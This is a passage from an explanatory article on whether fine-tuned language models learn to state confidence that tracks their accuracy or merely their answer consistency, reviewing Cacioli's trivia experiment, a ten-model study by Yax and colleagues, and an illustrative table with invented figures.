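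The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers determined the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. These targets measure accuracy, not consistency, as the paper's title suggests. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its target is 5% even though its answers are perfectly consistent.

Under the plan, training used only the questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. The attempt failed, with AUROC on new trivia questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

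In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format.

The rescued model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% at 95%, so both figures were about 18 points too extreme. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, perhaps because the training now included many false answers. On MMLU, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The result comes from one training run on one small model and needs repeating, but the explanation for the original failure is convincing. A model can't learn when to state low confidence from examples that rarely include it. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in reinforcement learning.

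It is less clear whether the model learned to state low confidence in errors it makes every time. Its ten wrong answers to a trivia question may all be different, so it could have learned to state 5% confidence whenever it was guessing. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring accuracy and consistency separately.

### What ten models learned about their accuracy

Yax and colleagues did this in September 2026, with ten small open models. They used multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without written reasoning, because two quantities can then be calculated exactly from the probabilities of the options:

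- **Accuracy** is the probability the model gives to the right option.
- **Consistency** is 1 minus the entropy of the options divided by its maximum, ln M, where M is the number of options. It is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all are equally likely.

If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the 97% option is right and 0.01 if another one is. A score that follows accuracy will therefore differ greatly between these cases, while a score that follows consistency will stay the same.

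The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers kept whole topics out of training, so a model might be trained on surgery questions and then tested on ophthalmology. Before any training, each model stated its chance of answering correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a probe on its last layer, to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. The copy could no longer answer questions itself.

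The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics kept out of training, and the correlation improved for every model on every dataset. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a written confidence score.

The average hides miscalibration on individual questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the trained score correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When plotted against accuracy for each question, the scores formed a U, high where the model reliably chose the right option, lower where it was undecided, and high again for many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. The score also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was near zero on many questions.

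Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The test questions were easy multiplications, and training had included easy additions and harder multiplications. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science or medicine, their scores were again closer to consistency. Across all the datasets, scores were closer to accuracy when the test questions resembled the training questions, and closer to consistency when they didn't.

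The order in which the models learned supports this account. Early in training, their confidence scores began to follow consistency, and this carried over to new subjects. On science and medicine, the scores began to follow accuracy only later, and only for questions in the training set.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network to test whether it had merely been reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. The scores still followed consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

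Yax and colleagues suggest that a model has access only to what it has learned, and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. It can detect how firmly it favours an answer on any subject, but it needs feedback on similar questions to learn that a firm answer is wrong. Their evidence fits this well, but it comes from small models that recall facts without reasoning. A model that reasons might notice a contradiction and correct a false belief, but this experiment couldn't show that.

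### Confident errors after training

A score that follows consistency can have excellent average results and still miss the most misleading errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states 95% for all of them. Training then teaches it to separate the questions it answers consistently from those where its answers vary (all figures are invented):

| Answers | Questions | Right | Score before training | Score after training |
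|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 800 | 700 | 95% | 87.5% |
| Varying | 200 | 40 | 95% | 20% |

Training lowers ECE from 0.21 to zero and raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.78. This makes it worthwhile, because a user who relies only on answers with high scores now gets a wrong answer 12.5% of the time instead of 26%. But 100 of the 260 wrong answers still have the highest score the model gives.

The percentile test can't find those 100 errors because they have the most common score, which 700 right answers share. Sorting the questions by difficulty would help only if high scores were rare among the hard ones. Even then, the test would also flag hard questions that the model can reliably solve, because its answers to them are just as consistent.

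Training therefore does more to make unusually low scores reliable than unusually high ones. Once a model uses the lower part of the scale, a low score is better evidence that it might answer differently if asked again. A high score on an unfamiliar topic is mainly evidence that the model would repeat its answer.

Training on graded questions from the topic where people will use the model is the most promising way to address the remaining errors, because that is where the scores followed accuracy in the experiment by Yax and colleagues. But the training questions had to be very similar to the test questions. After training on 18 medical subjects, the scores on three other medical subjects didn't follow accuracy more closely than consistency.
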